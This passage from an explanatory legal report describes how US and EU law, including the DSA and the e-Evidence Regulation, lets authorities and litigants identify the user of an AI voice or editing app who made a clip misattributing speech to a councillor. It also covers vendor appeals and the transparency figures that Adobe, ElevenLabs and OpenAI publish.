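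Vendors may disclose data voluntarily in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. A clip that misattributes speech to a councillor on the eve of a vote does not qualify. Even if the clip provokes death threats, the vendor's records show who made the clip, and that may not be the person making the threats. Adobe received no emergency requests from the United States in the year to November 2025.

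The councillor may first find that the local police see no crime, because most American states no longer prosecute defamation. The usual alternative is to sue an unnamed defendant and send the vendor a subpoena. OpenAI and Adobe each accept civil subpoenas only from two California courts, or from other courts once a California court has endorsed them. Both normally warn the user first, which gives the user time to object. Many judges also want evidence that the claim is sound before they unmask an anonymous speaker, and the council's own recording would help a great deal with that.

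The Act does not stop a vendor from giving a private person a user's name, although the vendor's own privacy policy or state law might. It does restrict giving that name to a government body, including a town. If the council's lawyer writes on the councillor's behalf, the vendor should ask for legal process.

A court can also forbid the vendor to tell the user about a request. Adobe (2026) reported 103 such orders in its 2025 financial year. After the company objected, the authorities dropped 19 and put a time limit on three. Few small vendors have lawyers to read each order that closely.

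### What European authorities can obtain

National authorities in the EU can send any intermediary an information order under Article 10 of the DSA. The order must concern specific users and identify them, for example by account name, which is difficult with only a clip. Each order also needs a basis in national or other EU law, because the DSA does not create the power to demand the data.

The e-Evidence Regulation is more powerful but covers only criminal cases. Since August 18, 2026, an authority in one member state can order a company in another to produce data, without going through the second country's government. The Regulation applies everywhere in the EU except Denmark, according to McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation*.

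Whether the Regulation covers an editing app depends on whether storage is a "defining component" of the service, according to the text in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2018)225*. Among law firms, ZwillGen expects the Regulation to cover many cloud software services, while Bird & Bird says it excludes software where storage is not essential. The Irish government, in gov.ie's *Definitions*, tells each company to assess for itself whether it is covered.

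The Regulation probably covers an editor that keeps projects online so that users can return to them from any device, but probably not a captioning site that returns the file and deletes its copy. A voice-cloning site falls between the two, because it may discard each clip but keep the clone for months. Letting users message one another would bring any of these services within the Regulation. Adobe has accepted that it is covered and receives orders through its Irish company.

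A vendor without a European office is still covered if it has a significant number of users in one member state or targets that country. Offering the app in a national app store can count as targeting, according to the Council of the European Union, but just having a website that Europeans can open does not. A covered company based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU.

The table shows what investigators can get from a covered vendor in the councillor's case.

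| Record | US criminal case | US civil case | EU e-Evidence order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, email address, payment details | Subpoena | Subpoena | Prosecutor or judge; any crime |
| Network address, to identify the user | Subpoena | Subpoena | Prosecutor or judge; any crime |
| Other activity records | Court order | Usually a subpoena | Judge; generally crimes with a maximum sentence of three years or more |
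| The typed sentence and the audio | Warrant | Only with the user's consent | Judge; same threshold |

An e-Evidence order does not have to name the user if its only purpose is to identify them, so police can start from the clip. But they may not be able to get the text the user typed to make it, because an order for that generally requires an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years. In France, for example, posting an AI-made montage of somebody's words online without consent or a clear label carries up to two years in prison, so French police could use an order to learn who held the account but not to see what the person typed.

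The company has 10 days to respond, or eight hours if there is an imminent threat to someone's life or safety. If the councillor goes to the police on Tuesday, the answer may arrive well after Thursday's vote. Orders for content or activity records usually also go to the authorities in the vendor's host country, who have 10 days to object on grounds such as press freedom or because the conduct is not a crime there.

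The vendor sees a standard certificate, not the order itself, so it may be unable to spot a weak case. The vendor can object if the certificate contains obvious errors, if the vendor doesn't hold the data, or if complying would break another country's law. American vendors may often use that last ground, because US law generally stops them from giving content directly to a foreign government. *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework* (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026) explains that a court then weighs the two countries' interests. The EU and the United States are negotiating an agreement to reduce such conflicts.

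Refusing an order without a valid reason can cost a company up to 2 percent of its worldwide turnover. But by the summer of 2026 many member states had not passed the laws needed to set up representatives, and Salgado and colleagues warn that authorities may not know where to send an order. Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) reported on the regulation's first day that significant gaps remained.

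The Regulation can also help people the police wrongly suspect. A suspect's lawyer can ask for an order, and the vendor's log might then show that somebody else typed the sentence.

### The user's appeal

The user may reply that the councillor agreed, that somebody stole the account, that the clip was satire or that the complaint was false. Staff can check the consent record for the first claim and the login history for the second. Whether satire is a defence depends on the vendor's policy. Somebody who did not make the original decision should hear the appeal, and the clone can stay disabled until then.

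ElevenLabs gives EU users six months to appeal. With a period that long, a vendor that deletes typed text after three months could face an appeal in which neither side can prove its case. The vendor should therefore keep the disputed record until the appeal period ends.

Appeals matter because a company with trained reviewers, such as Adobe, can be wrong in most of the decisions that users contest. Between February 17 and December 31, 2024, Adobe (2025) received about 790 appeals under its EU procedures and restored about 590 items or accounts. Most of the cases concerned nudity on Behance, its portfolio site for artists, so they are a poor guide to disputes over cloned voices.

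### What companies publish

Adobe publishes figures on data requests and complaints. It received 188 government requests for user data in its 2025 financial year. In the United States it provided some data on 241 of the 261 accounts concerned, and elsewhere on 37 of 72. Its first DSA report recorded 732 notices of illegal content, 730 alleging breaches of intellectual property and two concerning child safety. None was about a false statement in somebody's voice, perhaps because the notices mostly concerned Behance and the company's stock-image library, where such clips are unlikely to appear.

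ElevenLabs publishes a report form, a contact for authorities and its complaints procedure. It also says it issues transparency reports on its moderation and number of EU users, but the page describing them gives no figures. OpenAI has separate public policies for police and for civil litigants. OpenAI (2024) tells police that it discloses user data only under valid legal process or in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury.

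The European Commission's standard template for DSA reports, first used in reports published in February 2026, should make companies easier to compare. But the DSA's reporting rules exempt companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets, so a small voice-cloning vendor can lawfully publish no figures.
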